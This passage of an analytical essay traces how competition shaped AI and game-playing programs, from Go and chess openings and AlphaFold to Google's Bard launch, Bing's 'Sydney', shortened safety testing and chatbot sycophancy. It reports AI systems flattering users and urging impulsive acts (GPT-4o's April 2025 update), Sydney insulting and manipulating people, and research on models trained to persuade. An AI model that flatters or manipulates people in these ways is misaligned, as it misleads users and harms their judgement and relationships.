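The change looks smaller over a longer period. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) studied how players opened 118,348 games played since 1600, focusing on the first two moves, which strongly influence what follows. The mix of openings changed abruptly in 2018, but within a few years the pace of change had returned to its pre-AlphaGo level. Players had experimented far more in the 1930s. The variety of openings reached its lowest point in 2012, well before AlphaGo, so AI can't be the only reason modern players play alike.

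Beheim also points out that programs trained without human data arrived at many of the openings people already used, so Ke Jie's criticism of professional players was too harsh, at least for the first few moves.

Some players regret the change even if it helps them win. Lee Sedol, who retired three years after losing to AlphaGo, says he learned Go as an art, and that copying moves from an answer key is "no longer art". His remarks come from an *MIT Technology Review* article that smatovic (2026) shared on a computer chess forum in *Article*. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* describes professionals who train daily with KataGo and reproduce its moves instead of developing their own style. Scores based on the chance of winning can't measure this loss of art and personal style.

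### AlphaZero and Stockfish

Chess programs had been beating the best humans for years before DeepMind turned to the game. One of the strongest was Stockfish, a free program maintained by volunteers, which judged positions using rules written by experts. In December 2017 DeepMind announced that AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, had won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drawn the rest. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

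Chess programmers objected to the conditions of AlphaZero's match against Stockfish. Stockfish had to spend one minute on every move, so it couldn't save time for difficult positions. It also had little memory for its number of processors, had no library of prepared openings and wasn't the latest version. AlphaZero ran on Google's specialised chips, which made it hard to say what equal hardware would have been. DeepMind answered some of these complaints in 2018 with a 1,000-game match in which Stockfish had more memory and could manage its own time. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six.

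DeepMind had released only ten games from the first match and not the program itself, so chess programmers had to rebuild it. In 2018 volunteers started Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on the method DeepMind had described. Supporters lent their computers to play the millions of practice games it needed. It became strong enough to displace Stockfish as the best chess program available.

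Stockfish's volunteers responded by changing how their program judges positions. The project's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced on 6 August 2020 that they had added a small neural network trained on evaluations of millions of positions. The program kept its traditional search but ran at about half its previous speed. It was still at least 80 Elo points stronger in the project's own tests, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. A lead of 80 Elo points means scoring about 61% against the weaker side, counting a draw as half a win.

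Other estimates are higher. Copeland reported a claimed gain of 100 Elo points in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*. A month later, Doggers reported a gain of 130 points in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, but his figure compares Stockfish 12 with the previous official version, so it also includes any other improvements the volunteers had made since then. The volunteers kept the handwritten rules as an alternative until August 2023. By then the rules were about 250 points weaker than the network, according to Stockfish's documentation, as quoted in the forum post *SF wiki exploration*.

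DeepMind deserves some of the credit for Stockfish's adoption of a neural network, but probably not all of it. AlphaZero and Leela had shown that a program could judge positions better by learning than by following handwritten rules, and losing first place gave Stockfish's volunteers a reason to change their program. But the volunteers took this kind of network from programs for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, so it might have reached chess without AlphaZero, perhaps a few years later.

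### Human chess players

The new programs seem to have helped human chess players much less than Go players. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci compared more than 11.6 million moves with Stockfish's choices in *Computers and chess masters* (2024). The moves were played by the 20 highest-rated players of each year from 1985 to 2021, the top 20 under 20, the top 20 over 65, and these players' opponents. The best players improved gradually over the decades, while the juniors improved suddenly around 1999, when powerful home computers and the internet were spreading. The researchers found no comparable jump among the best players after neural networks arrived.

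Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, called AlphaZero his "hero" and said in 2019 that it had made him a very different player. He went 125 top-level games without a loss between 2018 and 2020. But Bilalić and colleagues measured his moves in 2018 and 2019 as slightly less accurate than at his peak in 2012 and 2013. He may well be right that the program changed his style, since a player can take more risks, and win more, without choosing better moves on average.

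Bilalić and colleagues attribute the contrast between chess and Go to how much players had left to learn. Before AlphaZero, the best chess programs were already about 200 Elo points ahead of the best humans. The researchers estimate that the new generation added less than 30 points, which is well below the developers' own figures. In Go, the best earlier program was rated around 2,000 and the best human almost 4,000, before DeepMind's system passed 5,000. Go professionals could suddenly learn from a program far better than anyone they had ever played, while chess players had been learning from superhuman programs for more than a decade.

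Evidence from chess in the 1980s suggests the same thing. West German players, who could buy chess computers, improved more than Soviet players, who couldn't. But the computers helped only players weaker than the computers themselves.

### AlphaFold and its imitators

Proteins are chains of smaller molecules that fold into complicated shapes, and the shape largely determines what a protein does. Working out a shape in the laboratory can take months, so some researchers try to predict it by computer. Since 1994 they have tested their methods in a contest called CASP. The organisers choose proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so entrants can't look up the answers. In late 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won the 14th contest by a wide margin, with a median score of 92.4 out of 100. At that level, a prediction is often about as accurate as a laboratory measurement.

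DeepMind at first gave only an outline of how AlphaFold 2 worked. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington used that outline and its own ideas to build RoseTTAFold, which was less accurate than AlphaFold 2 but much better than earlier methods. Both groups published their papers and code in July 2021. The prospect of a usable rival may have encouraged DeepMind to share its program, although it had already promised to make its work available.

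DeepMind was less open with AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including potential drugs. *Nature* published the paper in May 2024 without the code. Scientists could use the program only through a website that limited what they could predict and how often. More than a thousand people signed a letter protesting that other researchers couldn't check or build on the results. DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs was using the technology to develop drugs, so it had a commercial reason to keep competitors from running the program.

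DeepMind released the code that November, but allowed only non-commercial use and gave the trained model only to academics who applied for it. By then other groups were building their own versions from the published description, including the start-up Chai Discovery, the Chinese companies Baidu and ByteDance, and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose Boltz-1 anyone could use commercially. Chai Discovery and the MIT team reported that their models, Chai-1 and Boltz-1, came close to AlphaFold 3's accuracy on common tests. Both groups were reporting on their own products, so this is weaker evidence than a result from CASP.

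The protest and the imitators' new versions both put pressure on DeepMind, and it is hard to tell which mattered more. The new versions helped drug companies more than the protest did, because DeepMind's own release still excluded commercial work. All of these systems depended on decades of public laboratory data, including the rushed structures that Hill and Stein studied.

### Why improvement was easy

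Everyone in these fields could see who was ahead. A Go player wins or loses, chess programs play thousands of test games, and CASP compares predicted protein structures with measured ones. Frontier AI developers also compare their models on public tests, but these tests cover only part of what people want from a general assistant.

Safety is even harder to score, as Anthropic found with its danger thresholds. A developer can count how often a model helps with a dangerous request in a test, but doesn't know which requests attackers will try next.

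The Go and chess communities also copied methods easily, but only once they had enough information. Go professionals learned little from AlphaGo's published games and much more from programs they could query themselves. An AI company that wants to copy a rival's safeguards often has only a system card, which is closer to the published games because it usually leaves out the tools and training data needed to reproduce the result. Open-weight models and detailed research papers help more. But some details of a safeguard would also help people get around it, so a careful company may have good reason to keep them private.

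Mistakes also did little harm. A professional who tries a bad new opening loses a game. Stockfish's volunteers could test their network against the old version before releasing it, and a biologist who doubts a predicted structure can check it in a laboratory. People could therefore try many ideas and keep the ones that worked. Developers can also test a general model before release, but they can't reproduce everything that millions of users will do with it, and the model's mistakes can harm outsiders.

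For the same reason, it mattered little if some people didn't follow. The professionals on military service fell behind without making anyone else's play worse. With powerful general models, however, easy copying can itself create risk. Boltz-1 gave drug companies a tool that DeepMind had kept from them, which most people would call progress. But a group that copied a frontier model's abilities just as freely and left out its safeguards could endanger other people.

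## How rivals answered ChatGPT, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3

Three releases of general-purpose AI models surprised leading companies. OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 and let anyone download it. R1 works through a problem in writing before it answers. Google launched Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 and overtook OpenAI on many public tests.

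Rivals responded to each release within weeks, mostly with changes that customers notice, such as better models, lower prices and earlier launches. After R1, some also became more open. Changes in safety practice are harder to establish, because outsiders depend on leaked documents and on staff who talk to reporters. The best evidence concerns Google in early 2023, when its safety checks became faster and weaker.

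### ChatGPT and Google's "code red"

Google could have launched a chatbot before ChatGPT. Its researchers had published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, in 2017. In 2020 the company announced a chatbot called Meena but judged it too risky to release. By August 2022 it was letting consumers try only a limited version of a newer chatbot, LaMDA.

Meta released a chatbot called Blenderbot that August, but few people cared. Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, said it was boring because Meta had made it safe, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023). Blenderbot changed the subject when users asked about religion, while ChatGPT would discuss it. ChatGPT attracted more than a million users in five days.

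The big companies had commercial reasons for caution as well as concern for users. Google employees told the newspaper that the company held back new technology partly for fear of bad publicity. A chatbot that gives one answer also leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links, and Google might be liable if that answer was harmful or plagiarised. Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, said the company had lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation. After ChatGPT's release, Google also risked losing search users if it waited.

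Google's management soon declared a "code red". That December, Grant and Metz reported in *The New York Times* that the company had reassigned people from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to help develop AI products. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, later said he hadn't used the phrase himself, but Fortune (2023) notes that he didn't deny somebody had. Google's founders, who had left their daily roles in 2019, came back to review the plans. The company now intended to unveil more than 20 products in 2023.

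Google also planned to change its safety checks. An internal slide presentation, described in a *New York Times* article carried by Deccan Herald, set different standards for different products. For a demonstration of chatbot search, Google's priorities were accuracy, safety and removing misinformation. For other products, it would try to curb hateful, dangerous or false output rather than prevent it. The company also proposed a "green lane" to shorten its assessments of possible harms.

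### Bard

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft presented a chatbot for its search engine Bing. In Google's advertisement, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. Reuters pointed out the mistake, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost $100 billion in market value on 8 February, according to China Daily's *Alphabet shares dive after AI Bard flubs answer in ad* (2023).

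Investors were reacting to the error, but also to a disappointing presentation that day and to signs that Microsoft was ahead, so their response is not clear evidence that they punish inaccurate AI. Some may have wanted Google to move faster. A Google spokesperson said the error showed the importance of rigorous testing, and that the company would combine outside feedback with its own tests.

Google's employees had been finding worse mistakes in Bard. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reprints a Bloomberg investigation based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. One tester called Bard "a pathological liar". Another found that its instructions for landing a plane would often lead to a crash, and a third found that its scuba diving advice could kill someone. In February, nearly 7,000 people viewed an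 employee's message asking the company not to launch Bard.

Google scores its products' readiness in several categories. In December 2022 Jen Gennai, who led the group responsible for upholding the company's AI principles, told her staff that Google might have to lower some of the scores it required for a launch. Products would still need 100% on child safety, but on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, 80% or 85% might be enough instead of 99%.

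In March two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking Bard's release. Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, reprinted from *The New York Times*, says Gennai removed their recommendation and played down the risks, according to people familiar with the process. Gennai said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks to the document. In her view, the reviewers weren't supposed to say whether an experiment should go ahead. She told Bloomberg that a group of senior leaders made that decision. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March as an experiment, with a disclaimer and extra safeguards.

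Unhappy employees are more likely to talk to reporters, and some of their colleagues thought Bard was safer than competing chatbots. But two newsrooms obtained internal material, and Gennai's own account confirms that management went ahead after reviewers had raised concerns. The timing also fits competition as the cause, because after ChatGPT's release Google's top lawyer told research and safety executives that AI was now the company's priority and that they should fast-track projects. This evidence shows that Google accepted a lower standard of safety practice because a rival had launched first, though it doesn't show that Bard injured anyone.

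Google's performance improved a great deal in the long run. Before the code red, its engineers sometimes struggled to access the company's best models, and some began by experimenting with other companies' models. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager who had worked on Google's chatbots, told Bloomberg he saw positive changes from the pressure. Google merged its two main AI laboratories in April 2023, and by the end of 2025 it was alarming its rivals. The improvement took almost three years, whereas Google had weakened its checks within about four months.

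Meta responded by becoming more open with its models. In February 2023 it gave researchers access to LLaMA, a family of language models, and in July it released a second version for most commercial uses. These releases gave other companies cheap models to build on, though they weren't a complete change of direction for Meta, which had published open models before ChatGPT.

### Microsoft and "Sydney"

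ChatGPT's success threatened Google but gave Microsoft a chance to take customers from Google's search engine. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI since 2019, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, was already pushing every product team to adopt AI in the summer of 2022. In an email to colleagues in March 2023, the Microsoft executive Sam Schillace called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry now about things the company could fix later. He argued that whoever introduces a new kind of product first wins in the long run, and that a lead of a few weeks can be enough.

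Microsoft opened the new Bing to testers on 7 February 2023. Within days the chatbot, which called itself Sydney, had compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler and told Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* that it loved him and that he didn't love his wife.

Microsoft quickly limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 per day, explaining in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long conversations could confuse the model. The chatbot also began declining questions about its feelings. Digital Trends (2023) reports that by 8 March the company had raised the limits to 10 exchanges per session and 120 per day, saying that the quality of the experience was improving.

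This is roughly what Adler expects competition to do well. Customers could see the fault, the company was embarrassed, and its engineers began fixing it. The limits improved safety practice, but they came only after the launch, and the press prompted them more directly than any rival did. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, defended this order of events in WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023), saying that a laboratory can reveal only so much and that a company has to find such problems by testing with customers. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, agreed that companies face a trade-off, since a competitor may undercut one that tries to anticipate every conversation, but he thought Microsoft had released Bing irresponsibly.

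Mehdi's defence is weaker than it sounds, because Microsoft seems to have had a warning. On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT's launch, a user in India complained on the company's support forum that a chatbot named Sydney had called him "irrelevant and doomed" and told him nobody would believe him if he reported it. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but Microsoft acknowledged that Sydney was the codename of a chat feature it had begun testing in India in late 2020, and that it had used lessons from those tests in building the new Bing.

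The fault appeared before ChatGPT's launch, so ChatGPT can't have caused it, but it may help explain why Microsoft went ahead without fixing the fault. OpenAI urged Microsoft to move slowly, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by techyes, which copies other outlets' articles.

In its response to a British government request, Microsoft describes a Deployment Safety Board it shares with OpenAI, whose procedures date from 2021 and which reviewed GPT-4, OpenAI's next major model, before release. But Madhyamam, relaying an investigation by *The New Yorker*, reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing in India without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Microsoft first denied using GPT-4 in those tests, then confirmed it. If one partner could bypass the board, it was a weaker standard than its written procedures suggest.

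Competition doesn't fully explain the decline in Microsoft's checks. The company had begun to break up one of its largest technology ethics teams in October 2022, when it moved most of the members to other groups. In March 2023, it laid off the few who remained, who had worked on Bing and recorded concerns that users might become dependent on it or believe it was human. Natasha Crampton, who led the company's responsible AI work, said that hundreds of other employees still worked on ethics.

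### DeepSeek R1

R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's best available reasoning model, o1, on several tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek charged developers $2.19 per million output tokens (fragments of words), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. DeepSeek's app was free and showed users the model's written reasoning, which OpenAI hid. On 27 January 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value as investors wondered whether AI would need fewer expensive chips than they had thought.

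Sam Altman called R1 impressive, especially for its price, and said it was "invigorating" to have a new competitor. He promised better models and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* (2025) reproduces his post. On 31 January, three days after the post, OpenAI released o3-mini, the first of its reasoning models that people could use without a subscription.

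OpenAI had already said in December, before R1 came out, that it planned to release o3-mini around the end of January. The model's release soon after R1 is therefore poor evidence that competition sped anything up.

OpenAI's change to how it displayed reasoning is a more convincing example. On 6 February it began showing users a fuller account of how o3-mini reached its answers. It had been reluctant to do so because competitors could use the reasoning to train their own models, but R1 had made that secrecy unpopular. Users still saw an edited version of the model's original text, which helped them spot mistaken steps but couldn't be relied on as a complete record.

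Prices fell elsewhere too. In March 2025 the Chinese search company Baidu made its Ernie chatbot free, about two weeks ahead of schedule, and offered a reasoning model at about half the price of R1. In June OpenAI cut the price of o3, its strongest reasoning model at the time, by 80%. DeepSeek was part of the reason, but Google was also selling capable models cheaply by then, and models generally become less expensive to run as engineers find more efficient methods. In China, a price war had already begun in May 2024, after DeepSeek released an earlier model.

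OpenAI took longer to release a model that people could download. Soon after R1's release, Altman admitted that the company had been on the "wrong side of history" about open source, as Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reports. In August it released two models called gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. It had planned them for earlier in the summer but postponed them twice, and in July Altman said the company needed time for more safety tests.

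One of those tests was unusually demanding. Anyone who downloads a model can train it further and remove its safeguards, so OpenAI tried to do this itself. It trained the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version stayed below the level it classes as high risk. Outside experts reviewed the method. DeepSeek had published no comparable test alongside R1, so OpenAI wasn't matching a rival's safety standard. Competition pushed OpenAI towards a riskier kind of release, and it added a precaution to suit that risk. A company with less concern for its reputation, or less money for testing, could have released the model without the precaution.

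### What Nature's reviewers asked for

DeepSeek's own safety disclosure improved later in 2025 because of peer review, with little influence from its commercial rivals. The company had posted a paper on R1 in January and then submitted it to *Nature*, where eight experts reviewed it. The version published in September added safety evaluations and more detail about the training.

DeepSeek reported that R1's built-in safety was moderate and about the same as that of a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. R1 was safer when DeepSeek combined it with a separate system that screens risky conversations, but people who download R1 have to set up the screening themselves.

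The reviewers could insist on more information because DeepSeek wanted the prestige of publishing in *Nature*, which also helps to recruit researchers. This resembles the reputational route to higher standards, with a gatekeeper who could refuse to publish. However, people had been downloading R1 since January, eight months before the review, so the review raised the standard of disclosure without affecting the decision to launch.

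### How far open models trail

Open-weight models limit how long any company can keep an ability to itself. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that these models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. They were still behind in 2026. The average can mislead because an open model may match a closed one in mathematics but lag much further behind in work that takes many steps. For people defending computer systems, the lag in hacking ability matters more than the average lag.

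When open models lag by only a few months, a careful company can achieve less by delaying a launch. If it spends three extra months testing a model, an open model of similar ability may be available by the time it launches. Customers may have switched, and anybody who wanted to misuse that ability can use the open model instead. The extra testing still protects the company's own users, and its findings may help others, but the company would bear the full burden of a precaution that blocks only some of the danger.

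### Gemini 3 and OpenAI's "code red"

By November 2025 the positions of Google and OpenAI had reversed. On 1 December, 13 days after Google launched Gemini 3, Altman declared his own code red in a memo to employees. He wrote that this was "a critical time for ChatGPT", Fortune (2025) reports. He called for a "surge" to improve the chatbot and told staff to delay other projects, including advertising and autonomous agents, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025).

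OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The Verge had reported that the company moved the release up from later in the month to 9 December (cited in Sun, 2025). Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the model was not a direct result of the code red (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*).

Both claims could be true. Nobody develops a frontier model in ten days, so OpenAI must have begun GPT-5.2 before the memo. The memo could still have changed the launch date and how much work the company did in the final weeks. aggregoctt's *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*, a copy of a news report, says some employees reportedly asked for a delay to improve the model. This evidence is weak, and even if the report is right, the employees may have been concerned about the model's quality rather than its safety.

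OpenAI roughly caught up with Gemini 3 in performance. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* gives results for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro at high settings. The two tied at 62 on an index that averages three programming tests. GPT-5.2 scored 99% on a mathematics competition and Gemini scored 96%, though scores that close to the maximum do little to distinguish two models. OpenAI charged developers 40% more per token for GPT-5.2 than for the model before it, and one evaluation cost $1,294 to run with GPT-5.2 and $1,201 with Gemini, so OpenAI did not answer Gemini 3 with a cheaper model.

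OpenAI's response was narrower than Google's three years earlier. The company concentrated on one product and didn't become more open. It also postponed advertisements, which may even have benefited users. The account of reviewers being overruled on Bard became public only because employees leaked it. No similar account of GPT-5.2 is public, but that is weak evidence about how OpenAI checked the model.

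### From six months to days

If competition shortens safety checks, testers should get less time with a model before its launch. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its latest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. The report cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* identifies the model then in testing as o3 and reports that the sources attributed the shorter testing to OpenAI's wish to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

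One current tester called the change "reckless" in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. OpenAI replied that safety was still a priority, pointing to automated tools that make testing faster and to tests on nearly final versions of a model.

Automation could reasonably explain some of the reduction. Software can put thousands of dangerous questions to a model overnight and score the answers, work that might once have taken people weeks. By 2025 OpenAI also had two more years of experience than it had at the time of GPT-4. o3 built on o1, which the company had already tested, so evaluators weren't starting from nothing.

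But automated tests are best at finding dangers that people have already thought of. A person familiar with GPT-4's testing told the *Financial Times* that testers found some dangerous capabilities only after two months (Windows Central repeats the account). A week-long test would miss such a capability unless better tools could find it sooner, and we can't tell from OpenAI's reply whether they could. Testing a nearly final version can also miss dangers, because late changes can affect how a model behaves.

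Windows Central also cites an earlier report that OpenAI sent invitations to the launch party for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, before its safety team had run the tests. OpenAI could still have cancelled the party, but the invitations suggest that managers expected the tests to fit the launch date rather than determine it.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, had a similar complaint about time. Architecture & Governance's *The Trials and Tribulations of an AI Arms Race* lists a TechCrunch report from that April in which METR, an OpenAI partner, said it had had relatively little time to test the newest models. The complaint is useful evidence because METR spoke under its own name, unlike the eight people in the newspaper report.

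OpenAI's testers had six months with GPT-4 before its official launch in March 2023, but some members of the public were using the model while OpenAI was still preparing it. Microsoft had put an early version into Bing in February and had tested GPT-4 with users in India. The contrast between those six months and 2025 therefore somewhat overstates how careful the industry used to be.

Comparable figures for later models are scarce. OpenAI said that testers had spent 5,000 hours trying to make GPT-5 misbehave before its launch in August 2025, but that total doesn't show how long the testing lasted. It could mean 25 people working full-time for five weeks, or 125 people working full-time for one. A larger team can try more attacks in a week, but a week leaves little time to repeat tests after engineers change the model, or to notice problems that emerge only with long use. Companies don't always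 publish even basic results on time. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the promised report on its tests.

### The 40 to 60 per cent claim

A more precise claim circulating online is that competitive pressure has shortened safety evaluations at major AI laboratories by 40 to 60 per cent since 2023. EA Crux Project's *Racing Dynamics* attributes this claim to RAND and presents it as independent support for its own table of how long several kinds of test took before and after ChatGPT. The table's stated source is an analysis compiled from another page in the same project, and the table doesn't identify the laboratories or models behind its numbers.

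The numbers are also inconsistent. The table gives reductions of between 68% and 87%, which would contradict an estimate of 40–60%. One row lists a drop in initial safety evaluation time from 12–16 weeks to 4–6 weeks as a reduction of "68–70%", but going from 12 weeks to four is a reduction of about 67%, and from 16 to six is 62.5%.

The figure is not usable as evidence until somebody can point to the RAND publication and show how the change was measured. The *Financial Times* report is less precise but much better evidence, because its reporters spoke to people involved in the tests and OpenAI had a chance to answer. A reliable estimate for the whole industry would need a list of named models, showing when testers received each one, when the company launched it, and any major changes in between.

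## Whether customers reward safer models

Companies would have less reason to cut safety tests short if they lost customers by doing so. The commercial case for a race to the top depends on buyers preferring the safer product, or at least avoiding one they know to be unsafe. Chatbot flattery is a useful test of this because it can harm users while pleasing them.

### How training on approval produces flattery

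Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. A sycophantic chatbot praises a weak business plan or assures someone who behaved badly that they did the right thing.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they expected from AI. But it also cites evidence that people who compare answers sometimes favour the one that agrees with them, even when it is no more truthful.

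Those judgements matter because developers train models on them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains a model on examples of ideal answers. It then has the model write its own answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI has to decide how much weight to give each one.

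A modest change in the weights given to quality and user approval can change which answer wins. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 7 and 9. The honest answer wins by 7.7 to 7.2 if quality counts for 90% of the total, but loses by 7.6 to 7.1 if quality counts for 70%.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something like this happened to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI was preparing an update that combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

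The update did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no pre-launch test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression. It launched the update despite their doubts. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which quotes an investigation by *The New York Times*, likewise says that the company overruled concerns from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone.

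OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Sam Altman called the updated model "too sycophantic and annoying" (Goldman 2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*).

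A serious fault lasted less than a week in a product that 500 million people used every week. OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's personality, honesty or reliability block a launch, even when user ratings look good. This is the episode's best evidence for the commercial case, since users complained and the company raised its safety standards, or at least promised to.

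But user approval had also helped cause the fault. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". People seem to have liked individual answers that were disturbing only as part of a pattern.

### The return of GPT-4o

Four months later, customers objected to a change in the opposite direction. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5, which it said was less sycophantic, and began removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). Many users were angry, and one wrote in a popular Reddit post that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and that its warmth "felt... human", according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

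OpenAI gave in almost immediately. By 8 August Altman had announced, in a post that Willison reproduces, that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o.

Users had reasons to protest other than wanting flattery. Some had built their work around the old models and lost them without warning. The system that chose between versions of GPT-5 also broke down at launch, which made the new model seem worse than it was. OpenAI had already withdrawn the April update to GPT-4o, so users were asking for a less sycophantic version than that one. Warmth is also different from sycophancy, and Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT users revolt over GPT-5 release* (2025) says OpenAI was working on a warmer GPT-5 that wouldn't be sycophantic.

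In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. He said the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo included the goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Slashdot and The Decoder relay these details from the *Times* investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries's *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). The details suggest that managers saw a conflict between making the model safer and making it popular, but they don't show that OpenAI weakened any particular safeguard to meet the target.

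OpenAI (2026) says the protest directly shaped its next models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had more personality and let users adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. The company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, although developers could still use it in their own software. By then, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day.

That figure may understate how much people wanted GPT-4o, because only paying customers could select it. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users and 50 million subscribers that month, according to 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT returns to the top of the App Store after DoD deal* (2026). If OpenAI's 0.1% was a share of all users, it could be nearly 2% of those who could choose the model. Users protested a second time shortly before the removal, sending thousands of messages about the model to the chat during a live podcast interview with Altman, as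 Fortune (2026) reports. OpenAI could probably have lost these users without much harm, but by then it had also made the replacement warmer.

### What people choose in experiments

Protests show what the most committed users want. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about ordinary users. The researchers tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than other people did. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers picked posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models took the poster's side in 51% of them.

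In one of three experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a more candid chatbot. After a single conversation, those who used the flattering chatbot felt about 25% more "in the right" than the others and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Across the experiments, people rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the flattering model more and were more inclined to use it again.

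Each participant in those experiments saw only one kind of answer, whereas a real customer can compare several chatbots. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people each talked briefly to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one and one that challenged them. When they chose which to continue with, 54.6% picked the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

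Ignorance doesn't seem to explain this. In an experiment for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people easily distinguished strongly flattering chatbots from less flattering ones. Dan Jurafsky, senior researcher on the study by Cheng and colleagues, says in a Stanford University summary (2026) that users are aware of the flattery. A label warning that a chatbot is sycophantic might therefore change fewer choices than a crash rating does.

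Still, more than 45% of people in the choice experiment preferred one of the other two chatbots. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports, based on online discussions, that some users find flattery irritating and stop trusting a model that agrees with everything. A company could build a business serving such users. But they would be choosing a candid chatbot only for themselves, and the people who most need to hear that they are wrong may be the least likely to choose one.

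### Models trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) examined what happens when developers train models to persuade customers, voters and social media users. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for real politicians, and posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

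For each item, a model wrote two competing messages. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 audience members with different biographies, who each commented on the messages and picked a favourite. In one training method, the researchers trained the model to produce messages like the one most of the audience preferred. In the other, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments, so that it could learn which parts of a message had worked.

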